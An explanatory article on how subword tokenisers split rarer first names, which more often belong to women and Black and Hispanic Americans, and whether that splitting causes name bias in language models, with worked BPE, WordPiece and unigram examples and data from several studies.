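# How splitting rare names into subword tokens can bias language models

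## Names, tokens and the claim to be tested

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, process text that a program called a tokeniser has cut into units called tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Tokenisers usually keep common words whole and split rarer ones into several tokens. They treat first names the same way. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) give the example that a tokeniser may keep *Emily* whole but cut *Emilee* into *Emi* and *lee*.

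Someone who saw the two names on job applications would probably take them for two spellings of one name, but the model receives the first as one token and the second as two. In US data, the names that tokenisers split belong more often to women and to Black and Hispanic people. Language models routinely process names in résumés, applications and email signatures, and in the profiles and stored memories of chatbot users. If the splitting itself makes a model treat some people worse, then part of the unfairness has an unintended technical cause, and perhaps a technical fix. If it doesn't, changing how tokenisers split names would not reduce the unfairness.

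### How a model reads a name

Each tokeniser has a vocabulary, a fixed list of the tokens it can produce. Developers set this list before they train the model, usually with an algorithm that favours strings of letters that are common in a sample of text. A single-token name is one that the tokeniser keeps whole, and a split name is one that it divides into smaller tokens, called pieces. The same name can be single-token for one tokeniser and split for another.

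The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers that it looks up in a large table. Training sets these numbers by having the model predict words in a huge body of text and slightly adjusting the entries for the tokens involved after each error. *Emily* has its own row in this table, but *Emilee* does not, so the model has to start from the rows for *Emi* and *lee*, which it also uses for any other word containing those tokens.

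At this stage the row for *Emily* is the same in every sentence. Context enters through the layers of the transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models. An (2025) describes the central step, attention, in *Uncovering, Understanding, and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*. The model computes three new vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to average the values. If the queries, keys and values are stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and m is the length of a key, the output is softmax(QKᵀ/√m)V, where the softmax function produces the weights. The model adds this output to the token's old vector, processes the result further and passes it to the next layer, which repeats the procedure with its own parameters.

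What comes out of a layer is a contextual embedding, a vector for the token as it stands in this particular sentence. *Emily* in a sentence about a court case and *Emily* in a sentence about a birthday start from identical numbers and end up with different ones. For a split name there is a complication. Most current models, the GPT family among them, let a token draw only on the tokens before it. The vector for *Emi* therefore never includes anything from *lee*, and only at the second piece can the model put the name together. (BERT, an older model that appears in much of the research on names, draws on both directions.)

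Many of the studies report their results as Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings of the same items. For example, names can be ranked by how often they occur in a text and by a score from the model. ρ is 1 when the two orders match, -1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they have no consistent relation. Because it uses only the order, it works well for name counts, which can differ a thousandfold between a common name and a rare one.

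### Names as signals of race and gender

Researchers were using first names to detect discrimination long before anyone worried about tokens. The best-known example is the résumé experiment in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004), which tested whether employers treat equally qualified Black and White applicants differently. Ordinary employment data cannot settle this question because employers see things about applicants that researchers do not, so the experiment used invented applicants.

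To choose the names, the two economists searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for names that were far more frequent in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, what race they would expect a person with that name to be. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the birth records but which many people did not identify as such. Between July 2001 and May 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 résumés. They sent four résumés in response to most advertisements, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly assigned a Black-associated name to one résumé in each pair.

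Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-associated names and 6.45% of those with Black-associated names, a ratio of 1.5. The study assigned the names at random, so the names must have caused the gap. The study estimated that a White-associated name raised callbacks about as much as eight more years of work experience. A better résumé raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-associated names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-associated names.

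It is harder to say what about the names employers were reacting to, as Bertrand and Mullainathan recognized. If it was social class, names whose bearers tend to have better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks within each group, but the correlation ran slightly the other way in all four groups of race and sex. Recruiters may instead have found the Black-associated names odd and avoided them for that reason, but the names were quite common among African-Americans, and callbacks did not rise consistently with a name's frequency. Neither check has much statistical power, because each woman's name appeared on about 200 résumés and each man's on about 70. The finding is about groups of names and supports hardly any conclusion about a single one. Emily, for example, got callbacks 7.9% of the time, the lowest rate of the nine White women's names and lower than that of Ebony, Latonya,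 Kenya or Latoya.

The 50% figure does not hold across all American hiring. In 2022 Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, reported a much larger experiment of the same kind, with more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the country's largest companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the rate for Black-associated names. They suggest that very large employers may be less biased. Their fictitious applicants also got replies much more often (24% of the time), so a gap of the same number of percentage points is proportionally smaller.

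The same method is easy to apply to language models. A researcher keeps a text fixed, changes only the name and checks whether the output changes. The test is based on counterfactual fairness, which in An's account a model meets if the probability of each output would stay the same had the person's race or gender been different and everything not caused by it stayed as it was. The test makes sense only where the name should be irrelevant. For example, a model asked for the birth years of Adam Smith and Bessie Smith should give different answers.

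Even where a name ought to be irrelevant, it is an imprecise signal of group membership. The association between a name and a group is statistical, so a given Lakisha or Emily may not belong to the group her name suggests. Not everyone recognizes the association. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, showed 600 full names to about 4,000 people in the United States, who identified the intended race 85% of the time for names from their own group and 71% of the time for names from other groups. Respondents also guessed that people with Black- or Hispanic-associated names had less education and lower incomes, and they were about 20 percentage points less likely to take someone with a Hispanic-associated name for a US citizen than someone with a White-associated one. Researchers who use names to vary race will therefore often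 vary perceived class and nationality too.

Studies of names in language models are also limited by their categories. They mostly sort people by the racial and ethnic groups of the US census and by two sexes, which fits other countries poorly and leaves out non-binary people. Some groups are missing for lack of data. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, could not include American Indian or Alaska Native people because they found no first name in their source that belonged mostly to that group and met their other criteria.

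Tokens add another problem, which is specific to language models. When a researcher replaces Emily with a name from another group, the number of tokens may change too. Nayeem and Rafiei point out that a difference in the output could then come from either the change in tokens or the change in group.

### The claim and its rivals

"Bias" covers two different harms here. Representational harm is a demeaning association, as when a model more readily connects the names of a disadvantaged group with violence or incompetence. Allocational harm is the loss of something concrete, such as a job or a loan, because a deployed system decides differently. An and Rudinger mention résumé screening as one place where this could happen. Evidence of representational harm is much easier to collect, since a researcher can probe a model's associations in an afternoon, but it does not establish allocational harm,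 because a model may have an association that never changes a decision.

The claim that splitting names leads to such harms is really a chain of four claims:

1. The names of some groups are rarer than those of others in the text on which developers train language models.
2. Tokenisers split rare names more often than common ones.
3. Models represent split names differently from single-token names.
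4. That difference changes what a model says about a person or decides about them.

"Rare" in the first link refers to how often a name occurs in the training text, not how many people have it. Many people can share a name that is rare in the text because they are seldom written about, and one famous person can make an unusual name frequent. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, traced much of this chain in four models, and later work has mostly studied single links. Any link can hold while the next one fails. For example, a model might represent Emilee quite differently from Emily and still recommend the same salary for both.

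If a model does treat Emily and Emilee differently, there are at least three possible explanations. The first is splitting. The model has to assemble Emilee from pieces, which it does imperfectly, and it carries over what it has learned about those pieces from other words. The second is rarity. Emily is by far the more common spelling, so the model has had many more sentences from which to learn how the name is used, however the tokeniser splits it. The third is what the text says about people with the name. As An describes it, a model that learns from text full of negative comments about a group can come to associate those attributes with the group's members, whom it can recognise partly by their names. This can happen even with common names that are not split. Name bias can also arise without a tokeniser, as it did when the recruiters in Boston and Chicago preferred Emily and Greg.

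To help separate the explanations, suppose that developers gave *Emilee* its own token and retrained the model on exactly the same text. If splitting caused the difference in treatment, the difference should shrink. If rarity caused it, most of the difference should remain, because the model would still have seen few examples of the name and the new token's embedding would have had little training. If the cause was what people had written about Emilees, the new token might have no effect, or might even strengthen the association by tying it to a single token.

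Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers mostly compare existing names, which makes the three explanations hard to separate. Names that are rare in the text tend to be split, and in the United States they also tend to belong to groups about whom people write differently. This problem affects every link. Even the second link depends on more than frequency. Nayeem and Rafiei found that groups differ in how often their names get a single token, even after adjusting for how many people have a name and how long it is. They then compared names matched on these and other properties, but they still decline to call splitting the cause of the differences they found inside models, because they could not observe how often each name had appeared in training.

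Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, gave small open models a sentence with a blank in it, such as one about a person who has just turned 45, and asked which of two names fitted better. Across 300,000 answers, the models favoured names that were more popular and more strongly associated with White people, but the number of tokens in a name made no visible difference. This is limited evidence against an effect of splitting, because the names came from the 500 most popular for each sex in the 1980s and the 2010s, which leaves out most of the rare names that tokenisers are most likely to split. The study also measured popularity by the number of babies given a name, not by how often the name appeared in the models' training data.

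## How a tokeniser decides whether to split a name

The procedure that builds a tokeniser's vocabulary uses only strings of letters and how often they occur in a sample of text. It has no list of names or rules about them, so *Emilee* gets its own token only if its letters appear together often enough in that sample.

The most common procedure is byte-pair encoding (BPE), a file compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted for machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). Translation systems then typically had a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and needed workarounds for words outside it, many of which were names. Of 100 rare words in the researchers' German training text, 56 were compounds and 21 were names. A human translator can copy an unfamiliar name or respell it in another alphabet, so that *Barack Obama* becomes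 Барак Обама in Russian. The researchers expected that a system working with parts of words could learn to do the same.

Splitting was meant partly to help with rare names, because it keeps their letters. A system with a vocabulary of only whole words, and no workaround, must replace every name missing from that vocabulary with the same "unknown" marker, which makes Emilee indistinguishable from the others.

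### Byte-pair encoding

To train a vocabulary with BPE, a developer supplies a text and chooses how many tokens the vocabulary should have. The program then works as follows:

1. It divides the text into words and counts how often each word occurs.
2. It puts every character into the vocabulary and writes each word as a sequence of characters.
3. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, weighting each word by its frequency.
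4. It merges the most frequent pair into one new token wherever the pair occurs, and adds that token to the vocabulary.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.

Suppose the whole text consists of *emily* ten times, *lee* six times and *emilee* twice, and that the program breaks ties in favour of the pair it met first. At the start, e+m, m+i and i+l each occur 12 times, l+y occurs 10 times, and l+e and e+e occur 8 times each. (Sennrich and colleagues also attach an end-of-word mark to each word, which this example leaves out.)

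| Merge | Pair | Count | *emily* (×10) | *lee* (×6) | *emilee* (×2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + m | 12 | em·i·l·y | l·e·e | em·i·l·e·e |
| 2 | em + i | 12 | emi·l·y | l·e·e | emi·l·e·e |
| 3 | emi + l | 12 | emil·y | l·e·e | emil·e·e |
| 4 | emil + y | 10 | emily | l·e·e | emil·e·e |
| 5 | e + e | 8 | emily | l·ee | emil·ee |
| 6 | l + ee | 6 | emily | lee | emil·ee |
| 7 | emil + ee | 2 | emily | lee | emilee |

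If the developer stops after six merges, the tokeniser keeps Emily and Lee whole but splits Emilee into *emil* and *ee*. One more merge would make Emilee a single token too. If the text had contained *emilee* ten times and *emily* twice, six merges would have kept Emilee and Lee whole and split Emily into *emil* and *y*.

The counts in the table never rise from one merge to the next, and this holds for BPE in general. The merge that completes a name cannot have a higher count than the name's letter sequence has in the text. A name therefore cannot become a single token if that sequence occurs less often than the last pair the program merged. Longer names also need more merges, unless they can reuse tokens the program has already made from other words. Because the program counts strings, a name's count also includes its uses as a surname, a place or an ordinary word (Jackson, Florence, Grace).

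The order of the merges determines where a name is split. Emilee ends in *lee*, which is in the vocabulary, but the tokeniser does not use it there because the third merge made the *l* part of *emil*. In Nayeem and Rafiei's illustration, the same name is split into *Emi* and *lee*, which a tokeniser trained on a different text could easily produce. Real tokenisers split ordinary words in equally odd places. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Mistral model whose tokeniser splits *genders* into *g* and *enders*.

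*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as, in effect, ranking possible tokens, of which the developer keeps, say, the first 32,000. The cutoff is arbitrary, and strings just above and just below it are much alike, so researchers can use it as a natural experiment. Developers limit the vocabulary because each token needs its own row in the embedding table, which takes memory and computation. However, a smaller vocabulary turns the same text into a longer sequence of tokens.

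The count that matters is the name's count in the tokeniser's own training text, which can also differ from the corpus frequency defined earlier. Pawar and colleagues point out that developers often train the tokeniser on a different and much smaller text than the model. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the typing error *teh*, which is more likely to have its own token in a tokeniser trained on web pages than in one trained on carefully edited text. Splitting and rarity usually go together, but a name could be fairly common in the model's training text and still be split because the tokeniser's sample happened to contain little of the kind of writing in which it appears.

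After training, the tokeniser splits each word of a new text into characters and applies its merges in the order it learned them. With the six merges above, *emile*, which was not in the training text, becomes *emil* and *e*. None of the six merges applies to *miley*, which has the same letters as *emily* in a different order, so it remains five separate characters.

### WordPiece and the unigram method

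BERT uses a method called WordPiece, which Google developed. It also builds tokens up from characters, but it chooses each merge by a score:

score(a, b) = count(ab) / (count(a) × count(b))

Dividing by the separate counts favours pairs whose parts rarely occur apart. In the example text, *e* occurs 28 times, and *m* and *i* 12 times each. The pair e+m scores 12/(28 × 12), or 0.036, and m+i scores 12/(12 × 12), or 0.083. BPE merged e+m first because the two pairs were equally frequent and e+m appeared earlier. WordPiece merges m+i first because *m* and *i* always occur together here, while *e* also occurs in many other positions.

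If the scoring continues for six merges, with the same rule for ties, the new tokens are *mi*, *mil*, *mily*, *emily*, *le* and *lee*. Emily and Lee are whole again, but Emilee is now split into four pieces: *e*, *mil*, *e* and *e*. Two methods can therefore keep the same names whole and still split the remaining one quite differently. Because ties decide several of these merges, the example does not show that WordPiece generally splits rare names into more pieces.

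The calculation treats an *e* at the start of a word and an *e* inside it as the same character, as does *Tokenization algorithms*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and software for running them. BERT's tokeniser puts two hash signs in front of every piece of a word except the first. With those marks, a first *e* and a later *e* count separately, and e+m ties with m+i at 0.083. Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization* explains that Google never released its code for training the tokeniser, so the published formula is a reconstruction and nobody outside Google can check the details of the training.

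The hash signs also distinguish a piece from a whole word with the same spelling. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, give the example of *hitchhiking*, which BERT's tokeniser splits into *hitch*, *##hi* and *##king*. The last piece is a separate token from the word *king*, with its own embedding and an unrelated meaning. Likewise, if the tokeniser split Emilee into *emi* and *##lee*, the second piece would not be the token for the name Lee.

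WordPiece splits a new word by taking the longest string in the vocabulary that matches the beginning of the word, then the longest that matches the beginning of what remains, and so on. It doesn't use its merges for this, so it can split a word differently from BPE even with an identical vocabulary. In Hugging Face's example, a tokeniser that has learned *hu*, *gs* and *hug* splits *hugs* into *hug* and *s* if it takes the longest match, but into *hu* and *gs* if it follows the merges in order.

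The unigram method works in the opposite direction, starting with a large vocabulary of candidate strings and removing the least useful ones. Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization* defines a token's probability as its count divided by the total count of all tokens. The probability of a split is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, and the tokeniser picks the most probable split. This is usually the one with the fewest pieces, since each extra piece multiplies the result by another small number.

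To decide which tokens to remove, the program computes a loss for the whole text by adding up the negative logarithm of the probability of each word's best split. It then calculates how much the loss would rise without each token, and deletes the 10% or 20% of tokens whose removal would raise it least. It repeats this until the vocabulary is small enough, always keeping the single characters so that it can still spell any word made of them.

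On the example text, the starting vocabulary could hold every string of letters in the three names, and these strings occur 228 times in total. The token *emily* has a probability of 10/228, or 0.044. Without it, the best split would be *e* and *mily*, with a probability of (28/228) × (10/228), or 0.0054. Since *emily* occurs ten times, removing it would raise the loss by 10 × ln(0.0439/0.00539), or about 21. Removing *lee* would raise the loss by about 12.6, and removing *emilee* by only 3.1, so Emilee would be the first of the three names to lose its token.

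After that, the tokeniser could split Emilee as *emil* and *ee* or as *emi* and *lee*, which are equally probable here. Exact ties are rare in a large text, but even without one, a unigram tokeniser can choose at random among the likely splits while the model is training, so the model is trained on several forms of the same name. Standard BPE always splits a given string the same way.

### Accents, capitals and spaces

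None of the three names contains the letter *a*, so a tokeniser trained only on them could not represent *Emilia*. Real vocabularies cover far more characters, but names from other languages can still contain one that is missing. BERT's tokeniser then replaces the entire word with an "unknown" marker. In Hugging Face's small example, this happens to *mug* because the vocabulary lacks *m*, even though it contains *u* and *g*.

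Most newer tokenisers avoid this by falling back on bytes. Computers store each character as one or more bytes, and a byte can have only 256 values. A vocabulary that includes all 256 can therefore spell anything. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, starts its merges from bytes instead of characters, and its 50,257 tokens are the 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one marker for the end of a text. Other tokenisers start from characters and use bytes only for a character they lack. Either way, no name is unknown any more, but an unusual letter can take several tokens, each of which stands for only a fraction of the letter. (Some experimental models use nothing but bytes, which removes the difference between split and single-token names.)

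Accents cause a further complication because a letter such as *é* can be stored either as one character or as a plain *e* followed by a separate accent. According to Altıntaş and colleagues, the tokeniser of Alibaba's Qwen3 converts both to the same form before splitting the text, but those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.2 leave them as they are. These two models may therefore receive different tokens for two copies of *José* that look identical on screen, and *Jose* without the accent is a different string from both.

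Punctuation can prevent a name from being a single token, however often the name appears in the training text. Before counting pairs, most tokenisers divide the text at spaces, and usually also where letters meet punctuation, and they never merge across these boundaries. *New York* therefore cannot be one token in most vocabularies, and the usual rules also split names like *D'Andre* and *Anne-Marie*.

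Unless a tokeniser first converts all text to lower case, as one version of BERT does, it treats *E* and *e* as unrelated characters and counts *Emily*, *emily* and *EMILY* as separate words. People mostly write names with only the first letter capitalised, so that form is the most likely to have its own token. Pawar and colleagues show that the tokeniser of Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 keeps *Hollywood* whole but splits *hollywood* into *hol*, *ly* and *wood*. A name in an email address, or in capitals at the top of a résumé, may be split in the same way.

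Finally, many tokenisers attach the space before a word to the word. A name in the middle of a sentence then starts with a space, while the same name at the start of a text does not. Because these are different strings, one can have its own token while the other is split. A researcher who tokenises a name on its own may therefore count a different number of pieces than a model receives when the name is in a sentence.

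Nayeem and Rafiei measured how much capitalisation and a leading space affect whether a name is split. They ran 497,583 first names, most of them very rare, through 12 tokenisers. They counted the names that were a single token in at least one of eight combinations of capitals and leading space, and those that were a single token in the usual form in running text, with an initial capital and a leading space.

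| Tokeniser | Whole in at least one form | Whole with initial capital and leading space |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse | 20,020 | 14,528 |
| Gemma 3 | 16,371 | 10,108 |
| GPT-5, gpt-oss | 13,575 | 6,769 |
| Ministral 3 | 11,357 | 6,439 |
| Llama 3.1 | 9,131 | 5,148 |
| Qwen3 | 8,716 | 5,059 |
| GPT-4, OLMo 3, Phi-4 | 8,685 | 5,051 |

For GPT-5, half of the names in the larger count are not single tokens in normal running text. Some of these are probably counted only because they match a lower-case word or word fragment that has its own token. The larger count therefore overstates how many names a model usually receives as single tokens.

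### The tokenisers of current models

Most models whose tokenisers are public use BPE. Altıntaş and colleagues, who trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenisers, list it as the method of GPT-4o (about 200,000 tokens), Qwen3 (151,646), Mistral's Tekken tokeniser (130,000) and Llama 3.2 (128,256). All four can fall back on bytes. The paper on Google's Gemma 2 describes a unigram tokeniser, but the version that Hugging Face distributes specifies BPE. Hugging Face now describes BPE as the most popular method in its software library and lists Gemma among the models that use it.

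The older research on names covers a wider range of tokenisation methods. Of the four models that Wolfe and Caliskan studied, BERT uses WordPiece, GPT-2 uses BPE, and T5 and XLNet use the unigram method. A pattern that appears in all four is therefore unlikely to result from just one way of building a vocabulary.

Two current models that use the same method can still split a name differently. Pawar and colleagues compared four families of open models, and their place names show how much the splits can vary. Llama and Qwen keep *Helsinki* whole, while Microsoft's Phi splits it into *Hels*, *ink* and *i*, and Mistral into *H*, *els*, *ink* and *i*. All four split the much rarer *Raysko*: Phi into *Ray* and *sko*, Mistral into *R*, *ays* and *ko*, and Llama and Qwen into *Rays* and *ko*. *Ray* is also a man's name, so a model using Phi's tokeniser processes the start of *Raysko* as a token that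 also appeared in its training data in sentences about people called Ray.

Llama and Qwen have vocabularies at least four times as large as Phi's, which probably explains why they keep *Helsinki* whole. But a larger vocabulary does not always split fewer words. Qwen3 has more tokens than the Llama 3 models but keeps slightly fewer first names whole. In a sample of English sentences, Altıntaş and colleagues found that GPT-4o's tokeniser split 20% of the words, while that of Phi-3, with only 32,064 tokens, split 16%. Large modern vocabularies have to cover many languages, and tokens for Chinese or Turkish words don't help keep an English name whole. Whether a larger vocabulary helps with a particular name depends on the text that the developer used to build it.

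Different models can also have the same tokeniser, or one that treats names identically. When Nayeem and Rafiei compared their 12 tokenisers on 7,469 of the more common names, they found only eight distinct patterns. On every name, GPT-5 matched gpt-oss, OpenAI's open models, and GPT-4 matched both Microsoft's Phi-4 and OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. Results from several models are therefore not always independent evidence about tokenisers. But if two models split every name identically and still treat the people with those names differently, something other than the splits must cause the difference.

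Nayeem and Rafiei could include the GPT-4 and GPT-5 tokenisers because OpenAI publishes them, even though the models are closed. Google reports that Gemma 3 uses the same tokeniser as Gemini 2.0, so the panel also covers one generation of Gemini. Neither Nayeem and Rafiei nor Altıntaş and colleagues included a tokeniser from Anthropic's Claude. Of the half a million names, 4,052 were single tokens in all 12 tokenisers in at least one form, but Claude's tokeniser might still split some of them.

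## Whose names are split

A tokeniser's vocabulary depends on strings and their counts, so it can split one group's names differently only if people write those names less often or spell them differently. To measure this, a researcher needs a list of names with group labels, the tokenisers, and a count of each name in the training text. The counts are the hardest to get, because developers rarely publish their training text. Wolfe and Caliskan approximated them for four older models, but the largest study of current tokenisers had no counts.

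### Four older models

Wolfe and Caliskan took their racial labels from a list of first names that Konstantinos Tzioumis published in 2018. The list combines three sets of US mortgage data in which applicants stated their own race. Each name was labeled with the race its bearers reported most often. For gender, the researchers used the Social Security Administration's records of births in 1990 and assigned each name the sex with more births. This left 3,757 names.

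For more than 80% of the names, at least 70% of the bearers reported the same race. But the list contains only 69 Black names and 2,837 White ones. Wolfe and Caliskan suggest that unequal access to mortgages is one reason. The labelling rule probably adds to the imbalance. White Americans greatly outnumber Black Americans, so a name that is popular in both groups usually counts as White. There are 37 Black female names and 32 Black male ones, so a single name changes the percentage for either of these groups by about three points.

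Wolfe and Caliskan mostly counted names in reconstructions of the models' training text. BERT was trained on the English Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of free online books, so they used a 2017 snapshot of Wikipedia and an open copy of BookCorpus. For GPT-2 they used OpenWebText, an imitation of OpenAI's unpublished collection of web pages, and for T5 they used a rebuilt version of C4, a cleaned crawl of the web. XLNet was trained on BERT's two sources and three others that were expensive or hard to rebuild, so they reused the BERT counts. They justified this by showing that the counts correlated strongly with XLNet's splits, which is a little circular because that correlation is also one of their findings.

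The table gives the median number of times that a group's names occur in each text.

| Group | Names | Wikipedia | BookCorpus | OpenWebText | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White male | 1,216 | 28,455 | 3,074 | 13,593 | 163,014 |
| Black male | 32 | 21,857 | 2,644 | 12,138 | 125,743 |
| Asian male | 263 | 10,102 | 483 | 4,172 | 66,661 |
| Hispanic male | 243 | 8,384 | 274 | 2,215 | 30,760 |
| White female | 1,621 | 5,968 | 1,191 | 2,142 | 41,710 |
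| Asian female | 156 | 5,660 | 378 | 1,458 | 32,257 |
| Hispanic female | 189 | 3,372 | 219 | 679 | 13,149 |
| Black female | 37 | 1,566 | 578 | 1,034 | 16,843 |

White male names have the highest median frequency in all four texts. In Wikipedia, it is 18 times that of Black female names. Gender matters at least as much as race, since White female names have a much lower median than Black male names in every text. If more men's names than women's are also surnames or other words, as *Jackson* is, that may explain part of the gender gap.

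The tokenisers were also more likely to split rare names. Spearman's ρ between a name's frequency and whether it is a single token was .835 for BERT, .772 for GPT-2, .630 for T5 and .792 for XLNet. These values are closer to the maximum than they look, because ρ cannot reach 1 when one of the two variables has only two values. If every single-token name were more frequent than every split name, ρ would be √(3p(1 − p)), where p is the share of names that are single tokens. BERT's tokeniser keeps about 40% of the names whole, which gives a maximum of about .85. T5's keeps only 19% whole, which gives a maximum of about .69 and explains most of the difference between the two models.

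All four correlations are more than 90% of their maximum. In BERT especially, there is almost a frequency cutoff, with single-token names above it and split names below. There are therefore few common split names or rare single-token names, which researchers could use to separate the effects of splitting from those of rarity.

The shares of single-token names follow the frequencies fairly closely:

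| Group | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White male | 61.9% | 53.5% | 32.8% | 59.0% |
| Black male | 56.3% | 43.8% | 21.9% | 53.1% |
| Asian male | 33.1% | 37.6% | 19.8% | 39.2% |
| Hispanic male | 32.9% | 24.3% | 11.9% | 33.7% |
| White female | 30.8% | 21.1% | 12.2% | 26.2% |
| Asian female | 21.8% | 25.0% | 19.9% | 30.8% |
| Hispanic female | 12.2% | 8.5% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Black female | 8.1% | 54.1% (as printed) | 2.7% | 16.2% |

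The GPT-2 figure for Black female names is probably a mistake. It is higher than the figure for White male names, but according to the paper's text, White male names are single tokens most often in every model, and less than 10% of Black and Hispanic female names are single tokens in most models. The printed value corresponds to 20 of the 37 names, or about 54%. Two of 37 would be 5.4%, which would fit both the text and the low frequency of these names, so the decimal point may be misplaced. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, withdrew a different result and did not mention this number.

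An and Rudinger provide a rough check. They repeated the analysis on 5,748 names from US voter files, each with at least 200 bearers and a majority in one racial group, and again found that White names and male names were the most likely to be single tokens. When they looked for up to 30 single-token names per group with GPT-2's tokeniser, they found only 12 Black female names and 8 Hispanic female names. It would be surprising if Wolfe and Caliskan's much shorter list contained 20 single-token Black female names. However, the two lists come from different sources, and GPT-2 can split the same name differently depending on whether a space precedes it.

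An and Rudinger also counted how often 608 of their names appear in Wikipedia and BookCorpus. Single-token names were mostly more frequent than split names, but names split into two pieces were about as frequent as names split into three. The number of pieces may therefore be a poor indicator of how rare a split name is.

### Twelve current tokenisers

The 2026 study by Nayeem and Rafiei covers far more names, 497,583 in total. Its main source is Florida's voter register of June 2022, which records voters' race and sex, and the researchers added names from state baby-name records. Under 5% of the names (23,095) are a single token in at least one of the 12 tokenisers. Each tokeniser's vocabulary contains between 4,998 and 20,020 of these single-token names.

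The low end of that range is doubtful. It comes from DeepSeek-V3.2, for which the study found no single-token names in the usual form, with an initial capital and a leading space. A large modern tokeniser is unlikely to split every common English name in running text, so the test probably mishandled how this tokeniser represents spaces.

To compare groups, Nayeem and Rafiei used 7,469 names. Each name belonged to at least 100 people, at least 70% of whom shared a racial or ethnic group and at least 70% of whom were the same sex. Some of the 12 tokenisers split these names identically, so together they give eight separate measurements.

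| Group most associated with the name | Names | Whole in at least one tokeniser | Whole in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White male | 1,433 | 64.8% | 14.9% |
| Asian/Pacific Islander male | 286 | 57.3% | 10.8% |
| Hispanic male | 637 | 37.5% | 3.6% |
| Asian/Pacific Islander female | 289 | 35.6% | 6.9% |
| White female | 2,100 | 35.1% | 5.0% |
| Black male | 648 | 25.2% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic female | 1,197 | 16.7% | 2.5% |
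| Black female | 879 | 12.1% | 1.4% |

The gap between the extremes is as wide as it was in BERT. In each of the 12 tokenisers, male names are single tokens more often than female names, and White names more often than Black or Hispanic ones. Larger vocabularies and newer training text have not removed the pattern.

In the 2021 study, Black male names were nearly as likely as White male names to be single tokens, but here they rank below White female names. The most likely reason is the choice of names, not a change in tokenisers. Wolfe and Caliskan had only 32 Black male names, all common enough among mortgage applicants to make the list, while the Florida register supplies 648. The newer figure is therefore the better guide to distinctively Black men's names in general.

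These percentages count each name once, however many people have it, so they do not mean that tokenisers split the names of 88% of Black women. Common names are more likely to be single tokens, and many Black women have names that are also popular among White women. Both studies either label these shared names White or leave them out. In every group, the share of people with split names is therefore probably lower than the share of names that are split.

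### What remains after adjusting for popularity and length

Some groups might have more split names simply because each name has fewer bearers or more letters. Nayeem and Rafiei adjusted for both with a logistic regression. If p is the probability that a name is a single token in at least one tokeniser, its odds are p/(1 − p), and the model has the form

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × log(count) + β₂ × length + β₃ × male + a term for the racial or ethnic group

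Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change when that property changes and the others stay the same. An odds ratio differs from a ratio of probabilities, so the last column below converts each one into probability terms, assuming the comparison name has a 50% chance of being a single token.

| Property | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Chance, if 50% for the comparison name |
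|---|---|---|---|
| Log count, one standard deviation higher | 2.94 | 2.74–3.15 | 75% |
| Length, one standard deviation higher | 0.51 | 0.48–0.55 | 34% |
| Black, compared with White | 0.42 | 0.36–0.50 | 30% |
| Hispanic, compared with White | 0.47 | 0.41–0.55 | 32% |
| Asian/Pacific Islander, compared with White | 1.55 | 1.26–1.91 | 61% |
| Male, compared with female | 3.36 | 2.98–3.78 | 77% |

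Popularity and length both matter, but large differences between groups remain. If the terms for sex and race simply combine, a White male name has eight times the odds of a Black female name with the same length and number of bearers (3.36/0.42).

The count in the model is the number of Florida voters with the name, not the number of times the name occurs in the text, so these ratios do not show that tokenisers disadvantage Black or female names that are just as common in the text as other names. The remaining differences can come from the text itself or from the spelling of the names.

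The 2021 counts suggest how this could happen for gender. Among White names, the median count for male names is 2.6 to 6.3 times that for female names, depending on the text. If a man's name occurs several times as often as a woman's name with the same number of bearers, one would expect an odds ratio well above 1 even from a tokeniser that treats equally frequent strings alike. The Florida data alone cannot confirm this explanation.

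Asian Americans are a smaller group than Black or Hispanic Americans, yet their names are single tokens about as often as White names (46.4% and 47.2%), and more often after the adjustment. This does not fit a simple account in which minority names are split because they are rarer. An and Rudinger had noticed a high single-token rate for Asian names with GPT-2's tokeniser and suggested that the reason was their short length, an average of 4.4 letters compared with 6.5 for Black names and 6.4 for Hispanic names. Length may help to explain the unadjusted rate, but it cannot easily explain the adjusted ratio, because the regression already takes it into account.

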